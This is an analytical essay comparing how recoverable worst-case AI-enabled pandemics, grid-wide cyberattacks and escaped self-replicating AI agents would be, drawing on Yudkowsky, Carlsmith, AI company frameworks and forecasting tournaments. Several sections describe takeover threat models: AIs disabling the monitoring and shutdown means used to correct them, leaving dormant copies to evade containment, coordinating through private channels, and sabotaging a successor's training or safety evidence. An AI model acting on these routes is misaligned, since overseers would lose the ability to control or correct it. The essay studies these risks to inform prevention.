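# Could Humanity Recover? Worst-Case AI-Enabled Pandemics, Cyberattacks and Rogue Agents Compared

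## What makes a catastrophe recoverable, and what a critical try is

Artificial intelligence could contribute to several kinds of very large disaster, and researchers and AI companies worry about three in particular: a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, attacks on computer systems that cut off electricity and other essential services, and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one) that spread copies of themselves outside anyone's control. Comparisons of these dangers usually focus on how likely each is and how many people it would kill. Another question is whether people would get another chance if AI helped to cause the worst pandemic, cyberattack or escape of AI agents that anyone can realistically describe.

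Whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe affects how much has to go right beforehand. People mostly make dangerous technology safe by fixing it after it fails. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the builders change the design. This works only while someone is left who can investigate and has the means to rebuild. A disaster is recoverable if people can afterwards stop the harm, rebuild, and correct what caused it. Some writers think only losing control of AI would be unrecoverable. Others think an engineered pandemic could be too, and still others expect humanity to survive the worst case in all three domains.

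### Critical tries

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the unrecoverable case in 2022, when he wrote that people would have to get advanced AI right on the "first critical try". He returned to the idea in a 2026 essay, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed it. Yudkowsky argued that engineers can learn a good deal from weak AI systems because mistakes with those do not kill everyone. But once a system is dangerously capable, he argued, wrong aims would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the failure. He thought that with unlimited retries humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas hold up, and that most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

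Generalized beyond AI, a critical try is an attempt that, if it failed, would leave nobody able to try again. An attempt can be any occasion on which safeguards have to work, such as the launch of a powerful AI system, a company's effort to keep its models from helping someone make a pathogen, or a grid operator's effort to keep intruders out.

Whether a try is critical depends on what would happen if it failed, so a critical try can succeed, and people may never learn how close it came to failing. There can also be more than one critical try. If the first dangerously capable system behaves well, launching the next is critical too, unless something has changed in the meantime. A deadly failure doesn't necessarily make a try critical, because even if a great many people died, the survivors could still be able to learn from it. A try could also be critical if failure would kill nobody but leave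 everyone powerless.

### Global catastrophe, irrecoverable collapse and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does severe damage worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. There is no agreed threshold for "severe". The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites two proposals. One is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population, currently more than 800 million people.

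A nuclear war could kill most people and still leave the survivors with another chance. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, as smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years and crops failed. Another modelling team expects less soot and milder effects. He judges that even the deadlier war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Under the first estimate, about three billion people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1960. They could try to recover, but they might not succeed, and they would be much less able to deal with any other threat.

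In an irrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain what they lost. This has no global precedent, and the nearest regional one is the Americas after 1492, where epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population, according to an estimate in the same review. The survivors' descendants are alive today, but the Aztec and Inca states never came back. The deaths were only part of the reason, since conquerors held the land where survivors would have rebuilt. If the same diseases had arrived without an invader, the outcome might have been quite different.

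An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. An irrecoverable global collapse would therefore count as one. To cause extinction, a disaster has to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, is a standard example of a disaster that might do this, but some scholars think a few human populations would survive even that.

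### The worst realistic outcome in each domain

The worst realistic outcome is the most severe one for which someone has described a causal path that present evidence does not rule out. This is a low standard, so an outcome can meet it and still be very unlikely.

For pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from work by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases disrupt food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection with a long incubation period and no early symptoms reaches most of humanity before people notice it. Gopal and colleagues think both would most likely start with the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen that people had modified. For comparison, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. AI is relevant because it could speed up biology faster than people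 learn to govern the results.

The worst cyberattack would cut off electricity over a very wide area and keep it off. Water, fuel, communications and hospitals all need power, so most deaths would result from the length of the outage, with few or none at the moment of attack. The effects would be much the same as if governments deliberately shut down infrastructure to stop a runaway AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses such shutdowns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, and writes that losing digital infrastructure could bring supply chains to catastrophe and that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions.

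The third outcome involves self-replicating AI agents, which can obtain computing power and run more copies of themselves without human help. In a mild version, the copies persist as an expensive nuisance. In the worst version, they keep gaining resources and ability until they hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI or group of AIs would succeed if it tried to disempower all humans. These two versions are very far apart, and much of the debate about this domain is over whether agents could get from the first to the second.

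### What "loss of control" means

Writers use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The definition most relevant to recovery comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It focuses on cases in which AI systems actively undermine control, and treats separately the slower case in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose control. The active kind can happen only if AI systems have the ability to undermine control and a propensity to use it, and people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree on how likely that is. Some think extinction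 is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers both recoverable and final catastrophes. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency planning on the difference. If recovery would be extremely costly, a response plan is needed because recovery is still possible. If recovery would be impossible, response plans are useless and all the work has to come earlier. He adds that recovery can be impossible even if nobody dies. Humanity might survive at the margins of a world it no longer runs, with no prospect of changing that, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

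He also treats the boundary as movable. Whether people can regain control depends on both the AI and its circumstances, such as whether humans can physically cut power to a data centre. Better preparation could therefore allow recovery in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible, but with extreme losses. This seems right, though it assumes that defenders can tell beforehand which weaknesses matter.

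Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and counts passive surrender of control as well as active subversion. Whether an event meets that test depends on what people know at the time, and they may find a path weeks later that nobody could see at first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold. It defines the risk as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes a model acting on its own in ways that would count as theft or extortion if a person did them. A model that escaped its developer's controls for an afternoon could qualify. A headline about loss of control may therefore describe either a failed critical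 try or a minor incident.

### The thresholds that AI companies set

AI companies handle the three dangers separately. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which an AI system could make severe harm possible in a given domain. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI uses both the governance framework just mentioned and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the company's own approach beyond what the law requires. The table compares Anthropic's thresholds with the highest tiers of OpenAI's governance framework.

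| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI, highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two thresholds: (a) significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage; (b) a substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
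| Cyber | No separate threshold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Autonomy | AI systems in high-stakes settings could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and could evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it |

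Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, because it thinks this could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

The severity of the harm varies widely between thresholds. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In every domain, OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. Humanity has already recovered from events worse than both. A company can have excellent reasons to guard against harm of that size, but a model that crosses one of these thresholds does not by itself put everyone's future at stake. Only Anthropic's sabotage threshold mentions irreversibility, and it refers to an irreversible rise in the odds of a later disaster.

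OpenAI uses "Critical" in a sense unrelated to a critical try. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in September 2026 the model Astra became the company's first to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. How lasting the damage from such exploits would be depends on facts about power grids and repair crews that no test of the model measures.

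These rules are also changing. In 2025 OpenAI still listed autonomous replication as an area it was studying, outside its main categories, and it describes most of its current loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign of growing risk.

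### Four questions to ask of each disaster

The thresholds do not sort disasters by whether people could recover, so we need another way to do that. A starting point is the standard procedure for handling a computer security breach, which Gruetzemacher adapts for runaway AI. Its steps are preparation, detection, containment, removal, recovery and a review of what went wrong. Four questions follow from these steps, and they apply equally well to a pathogen or a blackout.

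**Can the harm be stopped?** Containment means stopping a harm from spreading, whether or not its source is gone. This is enough for some harms, such as an epidemic that ends once it runs short of people to infect. Hostile AI agents, unlike a virus, might plan ways around containment. Gruetzemacher warns that contained systems could leave dormant copies behind and start again when people relax their measures, so people who contained the systems without removing them would have to start over. Human attackers fall in between, since they adapt, but police can arrest them and they can lose interest.

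**Who and what is left?** The number of survivors matters, and so do their skills and institutions. Two disasters with equal death tolls can leave very different prospects for recovery if one mainly kills the people who run waterworks and power stations. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether governments still function and humanity still has real choices about its future. By that standard, a world with every building intact could be worse off than one in ruins if its survivors no longer governed themselves.

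**Do the means of repair survive?** Repairs depend on other things that may also be broken. After a total shutdown, engineers have to perform a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power, and the factories that make replacement parts also need electricity. Runaway agents add a further difficulty because they run on the same data centres, networks and power supplies that people depend on. In the most extreme response that Gruetzemacher considers, authorities shut down the power and production needed for repairs, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome.

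**Can the lesson be applied before the next attempt?** Survivors need to know what went wrong, and they need the time and authority to change it before somebody runs the same risk again. They may have neither, even after a disaster that would be recoverable on its own, if the knowledge behind a pathogen is still circulating or a rival company is about to launch a similar model. People may also never find out that something went wrong. Anthropic notes in its sabotage threshold that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. For instance, an AI system might tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence used to judge the successor's safety. People would then start the next attempt believing that the last one had gone well.

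## The view that only losing control of AI allows no second attempt

Progress in containing a virus or repairing a damaged grid tends to accumulate, because neither plans against the people dealing with it. If engineers restart one power station, for example, they can use it to restart the next. A capable AI system trying to stop people from regaining control could attack the first station. It would have reason to attack whatever mattered most to the recovery, such as the monitoring that exposed it, the means of switching it off, and the people most likely to respond.

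Another difference is that epidemics eventually slow down by themselves, while people facing an AI that was still gaining money, computing power and copies of itself would be worse off every month. Having some survivors would not help much either. A few thousand people on remote islands could outlast a pandemic by luck, but an AI that controlled everywhere else could attack them later, or leave them alive with no say in what happened next.

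Human hackers are adversaries too, but they live in the society they attack and need its food and electricity, whereas an AI would need electricity but not the society.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their concern is superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and sets out its reasons for thinking humanity would lose to a superintelligence. Such a system could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies nobody had anticipated. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to computer security, where a defence has to hold in every odd case that an intelligent opponent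 might exploit, and with AI that opponent could be the system inside the defences.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder a hostile AI, and cheaper models could monitor it for signs of malice. New weapons might still take a long time to develop. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, would also oppose a takeover by any single agent. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would succeed, but a successful one would be no less final.

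### The 2026 essay on irretrievability

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He says a project has "oneshotness" if a bad enough failure rules out another attempt, and he suggests "irretrievability" as a name that might be harder to misunderstand. Most of the essay discusses historical cases, and the one most relevant to recovery is the loss of a spacecraft.

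NASA's Viking 1 lander operated on Mars for six years. No technician could reach it, so its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. By November 1982 its battery was wearing out, and controllers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna was no longer aimed at Earth, so the lander could not receive any further updates, including one to undo the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

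The update system existed to handle faults like the battery trouble, but the repair damaged that system and ended the mission. Yudkowsky argues that being able to send updates had never made the lander accessible, just as wings hold an aircraft up without making it weightless. Engineers could fix many faults from Earth, but any fault in the update system itself left them with a broken machine on another planet.

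The means of correcting an AI system are whatever people use to notice that it is going wrong and change it, including monitoring, retraining, shutdown and people with the authority to order them. A system that disabled all of these would be as impossible to correct as Viking was. The comparison understates the danger in one way, because the lander lost its antenna by accident and an AI might disable its controls on purpose. But it may overstate how hard recovery would be, since engineers had only one channel to Viking and people have many ways to interfere with computers on Earth, including cutting off their power.

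Pandemics and blackouts can also damage the people and equipment needed for recovery. A pandemic could kill the people who make vaccines, and a blackout could cut off the telephones that repair crews use. But this damage would be a side effect, and some of those people would probably survive and some telephones would probably still work.

Yudkowsky uses his other main example to answer the objection that AI would fail gradually, or in many small ways, and so give people time to react. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give France time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another,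 and France could lose many individual fights without losing the war. But it could not fight the war a second time, and it had no time to rebuild the line between one battalion and the next.

In the same way, Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that could not. Critics think those experiments can teach people far more than he thinks. One of them, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, still agrees in the discussion below the essay that "There will be critical tries", with some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of AI ability.

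How final a failure is depends on who is left unaffected. Yudkowsky notes that the loss of a space probe can be irretrievable for its mission but not for humanity. Allied armies were able to liberate France four years after it fell because Germany had not defeated everyone. After a global AI takeover, no one would be left to help.

### Whether every extinction risk is one-shot

A commenter under the essay asked whether there is any extinction risk that humanity would get more than one chance to solve. If there isn't, then being a one-shot problem doesn't distinguish AI from other extinction risks. The commenter gave three test cases: an asteroid about to hit the Earth, global warming that continues until farming becomes impossible, and genetically engineered people who are much cleverer than everyone else but turn out to be psychopaths and organise a genocide.

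Another commenter proposed that a critical try is one where trying is likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence qualifies, because it could stop anyone from launching another, for example by killing them. An asteroid is more like a deadline, because if there is time, people can send a mission to deflect it, see what happens and send a second. But nobody could find out whether a shield close to the Earth worked until the asteroid arrived.

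In response to the three cases, Yudkowsky accepted that the asteroid is one-shot. He thought it would be hard for global warming to kill everyone, though a runaway release of methane that made the Earth like Venus would be irreversible. Ordinary warming is difficult to reverse, and in his view it resembles life's problems in general, where things keep happening and nobody can return to an earlier point. He considered the problem of engineered people significantly easier than AI, but said that it could be one-shot for all of humanity, and that the same was true of genetic changes made on such a scale that they spread irreversibly through the human gene pool.

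So Yudkowsky does not think AI is the only danger humanity might be unable to recover from. Carlsmith makes the more general point that, by definition, people don't get to learn from failure when a risk is existential. This need not be worrying if failure is very unlikely. His example is a small experiment near a supervolcano, which would be a critical try if it had any chance at all of setting off an eruption that killed everyone. Neither of them says, in these discussions, whether an engineered pandemic or a long blackout could be final. The claim that *only* AI allows no second attempt therefore depends on the further premise that those other disasters would leave enough people, with enough resources, to recover.

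The commenter's proposal does help show how a pandemic differs from an AI takeover. A pandemic would prevent further attempts only if the survivors were too few or too badly situated to recover. After a takeover by a hostile superintelligence, the number of survivors would hardly matter, because the AI would still be there to stop them.

Somebody also asked whether the AI would have only one chance to take over. A commenter replied that both sides in a war have only one chance, yet one of them wins, so a side only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent. The commenter also doubted that defeating one takeover attempt would give people lasting protection against the next. If that is right, humans would have to defeat every attempt by any AI.

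### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

These arguments mostly assume superintelligence. Agents that can copy themselves might appear well before that, and Carlsmith's analysis helps show whether their escape would also be final. He places the first critical try at the point when AIs first hold a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on the outcome depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AIs must act and whether they act together.

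An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they have a common origin and are working towards the same outcome in the world. Ten thousand escaped copies could therefore be a single agent, but they would be ten thousand agents if each cared mainly about what happened to itself. He thinks people can prevent an AI from gaining a unilateral advantage, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI.

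Self-replicating agents short of superintelligence probably couldn't defeat humanity on their own. Copying gives an agent more workers, but they are no cleverer than the original, and they would face governments, companies and all the AI systems those already run. To win, the copies would need to gain computing power faster than their opponents for a long time without anyone stopping them. Carlsmith does list self-copying among the ways a single agent might gain power dangerously fast, so it would be wrong to rule this out.

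A set of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to join forces and would succeed in taking over if they did. Carlsmith expects this to be harder to avoid, because people are likely to use AIs to guard against other AIs. Defending a network against an AI hacker may require an AI defender, and supervising an AI assistant that nobody understands may require another AI. The guards and the AIs they watch could eventually have enough combined power to take over.

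Escaped agents of moderate ability would not have this advantage on their own. They might join a group that did by winning over the AIs that run a country's defences. That would depend more on how much people had handed over to those AIs than on how many copies had escaped. People could prevent this by denying AIs private ways to communicate. Carlsmith thinks this defence may be important against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult to maintain against much more capable ones.

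The other two kinds require no cooperation. In a *short-term correlation* advantage, humans would lose power if enough AIs sought it in harmful ways within a short period, even if each acted alone. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could prompt many AIs to act at once, because their chances would suddenly look better. A visible attempt by one AI could have the same effect. Copies of a single model might be especially prone to this, since they would tend to react to the same news in the same way. But the AIs that acted would together need enough power to overwhelm the human response, and a population of escaped agents running on stolen or rented computers might have very little.

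A *long-term correlation* advantage is the same advantage spread over a longer period. Carlsmith illustrates it with self-replicating agents. One escapes from an AI company and copies itself across data centres in one country, and some time later an unrelated agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people cannot notice, contain and correct it, humans could be completely disempowered, even if the agents were fighting each other.

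This seems the most likely way for agents short of superintelligence to do something irreversible, because no single agent or group has to be able to take over. Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to prevent than the short-term kind. If two escapes happen six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. So the outcome depends on whether defenders can remove agents faster than new ones escape. As long as they can, people could recover from each escape.

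The escape of a self-replicating agent is therefore not automatically a failed critical try, and the line between the two may be blurred. Carlsmith notes that an attempted takeover would have some probability of success, so the chances might rise steadily from one system to the next without any clear moment when AIs gained a decisive advantage.

### What forecasters expected

If AI catastrophes are different in kind from other catastrophes, people who estimate these risks should think them more likely to end in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly over short periods. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a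 tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. It is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The pathogen figures below are from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the AI figures are from Hadshar's companion analysis. All cover the period to 2100.

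| Danger | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | about 33% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters' estimates support the view that AI is different. They imply that a catastrophe caused by AI is about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by an engineered pathogen. For a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons, the implied chance of extinction is about 2%, also well below that for AI.

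The experts' forecasts do not support this view. Biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a higher ratio than AI experts gave AI. The biorisk experts did not share the superforecasters' confidence that a pandemic would leave survivors, but since each group was judging its own field, the comparison doesn't show that any one panel of experts would have ranked pathogens above AI.

Neither ratio for pathogens is very reliable. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly from groups that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the experts as representative of their field. The organisers also kept these questions out of the tournament's debates, for fear that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer. Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction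 from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while their estimate of catastrophe moved much less. Their ratio must therefore have started several times higher than 1%.

For all causes combined, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives tournament medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, against 9% and 1% among superforecasters. The extinction median is therefore 30% of the catastrophe median for experts and 11% for superforecasters. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

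The ratio for AI also depends on the date. Calculated from the medians that Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' ratio is 1% for the period to 2030, 4% to 2050 and 18% to 2100. The AI experts' ratio rises from 6% to 22% and then 25%. The ratios would rise like this if forecasters thought that early disasters would involve weaker systems, which could do great damage without being able to cause extinction. This pattern fits the distinction between self-replicating agents and superintelligence, though no one asked the forecasters about that directly. The dates deserve less weight because they reflect 2022 expectations of how fast AI would progress.

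Forecasters who scored highly at predicting other participants' answers gave AI much lower ratios, about 5% among superforecasters and 8% among AI experts, though the figure for AI experts comes from only five people. Hadshar cautions that nobody knows whether skill at that task carries over to forecasts about the distant future.

Extinction is too narrow a test for AI. Forecasters who doubted that AI would kill everyone pointed to the difficult logistics, and to the millions of people who live so remotely that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. These are reasons to expect survivors, but not to expect that they would be in control. If AI permanently disempowered humanity but left a billion people alive, the tournament would not have counted that as extinction. The ratio for AI therefore probably understates how often forecasters would have expected a catastrophe to be final. The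 ratio for pathogens also leaves out a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

Later forecasts have focused on how likely the disasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a newer panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, both from any cause and directly from AI. In another of the institute's studies, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. This fivefold increase is serious, but it doesn't show how many such epidemics would leave humanity unable to recover.

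Another difficulty is that the two dangers overlap. Forecasters listed biological weapons among the means by which an AI might kill people, and in the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI starts a pandemic on its way to taking over. Williams suggests that the biorisk experts may have been thinking of cases in which an AI deliberately releases a pathogen. If so, part of their one-in-three ratio reflects the danger of AI takeover as much as that of pandemics.

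## The view that an engineered pandemic could be just as final

An engineered pathogen could not plan against the people fighting it, but it would copy itself, so the epidemic would soon stop depending on whoever started it. Arresting the attacker the next morning would not slow the spread, and an attacker who regretted the release would be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

A pandemic could also reach everyone. The survivors of most disasters can get help from people the disaster did not reach, as France did in 1944. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, point out that even at the height of the Cold War, a nuclear exchange aimed at cities would not have seriously threatened most countries in the southern hemisphere. They think a severe enough pandemic would threaten every unprepared country, and no country was prepared when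 they wrote.

In both their "Wildfire" and "Stealth" scenarios, societies collapse because too few people are left doing the work that keeps everyone else alive.

### Wildfire: fear empties essential jobs

A Wildfire pandemic begins with a disease that is visibly deadly and spreads very easily. Most people stay at home, as they did during COVID-19. They can do this only while others deliver food, water and electricity and keep order. Many of those workers cannot avoid contact with other people, and few have better protection than an N95 mask. In tests, these masks blocked 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly, and sometimes less than 60% when worn loosely.

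Some of the workers die or become too ill to work, and others stay away because they fear dying or infecting their families. Once enough are missing, some households run out of food or water and have to go out to look for it. This spreads the disease, which drives more workers away and leaves more households without supplies. Eventually the police can no longer keep order.

Gopal and colleagues distinguish people who run the most vital services from people who maintain the equipment and make the spare parts. Society can manage without the second group at first, but within weeks or months stocks run out and machines break down. Deaths would therefore far exceed those from the disease. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that three billion people would starve if the world lost the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser.

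Fear alone could cause much of this damage. If stories spread of workers carrying the disease home and killing their families, others might reasonably refuse to go to work, and a country could lose its electricity supply even if cases were already falling.

Gopal and colleagues define a Wildfire disease as one that kills more than a fifth of the people who catch it and spreads at least as readily as the Omicron variant of COVID-19. By their figures, COVID-19 killed about 0.25% of those infected, so a Wildfire disease would be at least 80 times as deadly. They find only one natural disease in four thousand years that might have met both conditions, and put the chance of a natural Wildfire pandemic at no more than 0.1% a year. They put the chance of a deliberate release much higher, between a low single-digit and a low double-digit percentage a year, but only if instructions for making such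 a pathogen become widely available and little prevents people from following them. They expect this to happen eventually.

The least certain step in the argument is how workers would behave. Nobody knows what share of a power station's staff would turn up for work if one in five people who caught the disease were dying, and Gopal and colleagues list this among the open questions. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europe's population, and European civilisation faltered but recovered. That offers some reassurance, but medieval Europeans mostly ate food grown nearby and did not depend on a power grid or a water company.

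### Stealth: most people catch it before anyone notices

In a Stealth pandemic, the infection causes mild symptoms or none at first, and severe illness or death only years later. It spreads around the world while people go about their normal lives. Laboratories would probably not detect it, because doctors rarely order a genetic analysis of what looks like a common cold. By the time the first victims become seriously ill, most of humanity is already infected.

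Containment at that point would protect only the people who were not yet infected. For everyone else, the outcome would depend on whether researchers could find a treatment before most essential workers became too ill to work. Gopal and colleagues do not claim to know how people would react to learning that they and nearly everyone around them would probably die. People might work together to save what they could, or they might withdraw in despair.

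Early discovery would help but might not be enough. Governments would have to impose disruptive restrictions before anyone had been hospitalised or died, when only scientists were alarmed. COVID-19 showed how hard it is to contain a disease that a large minority does not believe in, even when hospitals are full.

No known disease behaves like this. Untreated HIV typically kills after eight to ten years, but it spreads slowly. Tuberculosis lies dormant in about two billion people and kills a small fraction of them each year, though that is still more than a million people. Gopal and colleagues therefore think a natural Stealth pandemic is very unlikely, but they worry that someone might eventually make one deliberately. If someone noticed it early, the long delay would give researchers years to look for a treatment, whereas in a Wildfire pandemic they might have weeks.

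### How a delay becomes a number of infections

Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people doubles at a roughly steady rate. Multiplying that rate by the delay before people respond gives the number of doublings. If 100 people have the infection at the start, the number who have it when the response begins is:

100 × 2^(weeks of delay × doublings per week)

The table works this out for two imaginary diseases.

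| Delay before the response | Doubling once a week | Doubling twice a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| 8 weeks | 25,600 | 6.6 million |
| 12 weeks | 410,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 16 weeks | 6.6 million | nearly everyone who can catch it |

The formula gives 430 billion infections for the last cell, about fifty times the world's population. Growth slows as the infection runs short of new people, so the highest figures are overestimates. The early figures are more useful. If health workers can trace and isolate up to 10,000 cases, they would have six to seven weeks to act against the slower disease, and three to four against the faster one, before the epidemic exceeded their capacity. Responding four weeks earlier cuts the number of infections by a factor of 16 for the slower disease and 256 for the faster.

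People would notice a Wildfire disease quickly because it would be killing them, so most of the delay would come from the response. Omicron infected about half of Europeans and a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people. The United States aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, but even if it met that goal, a disease that spread as fast as Omicron would infect a large share of the population first.

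A Stealth disease goes undiscovered for so long that its speed of spread hardly matters. If infections doubled every month without slowing, 100 would become 6.7 billion in 26 months. A disease that stayed hidden for three years could spread much more slowly than COVID-19 and still reach most of the world.

### An organism that could live without people

People on an island or in a bunker can wait until an ordinary epidemic has run out of people to infect, then come back. Waiting would not work if the organism could also live in soil, water, animals or plants.

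In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror life", which might do this. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost only one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. It does not exist, but scientists might one day make it in a laboratory. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that it could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

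The main concern is mirror bacteria. Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise natural bacteria and might not recognise mirror ones. WHO thinks mirror bacteria could plausibly cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants. It also thinks they could spread like an invasive species and irreversibly damage ecosystems and the food supply. Few existing antibiotics would work. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, though making and distributing enough of them would be very hard. WHO doubts that anyone could do the same for every other species at risk.

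If this is right, mirror bacteria would come closer than any ordinary pandemic to the finality that Yudkowsky attributes to AI. Survivors might have no safe place to wait, and the outbreak might never end. Their crops and livestock could also be at risk. The bacteria might prevent people from rebuilding just by being everywhere, without any intent to stop them.

This conclusion is uncertain. WHO hedges its statements about what mirror bacteria would do with "might" and "could". *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a reply published about a week after the warning, was written by a non-biologist who had looked into the subject before and doubted that it could cause a global catastrophe. The writer still credited the scientists' technical report with filling in the details of how one could happen. The obvious way to settle the question would be to make a mirror bacterium and see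 what it does, but if the scientists are right, that experiment would itself be a critical try.

WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. It could come sooner if AI speeds up biology. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the parts.

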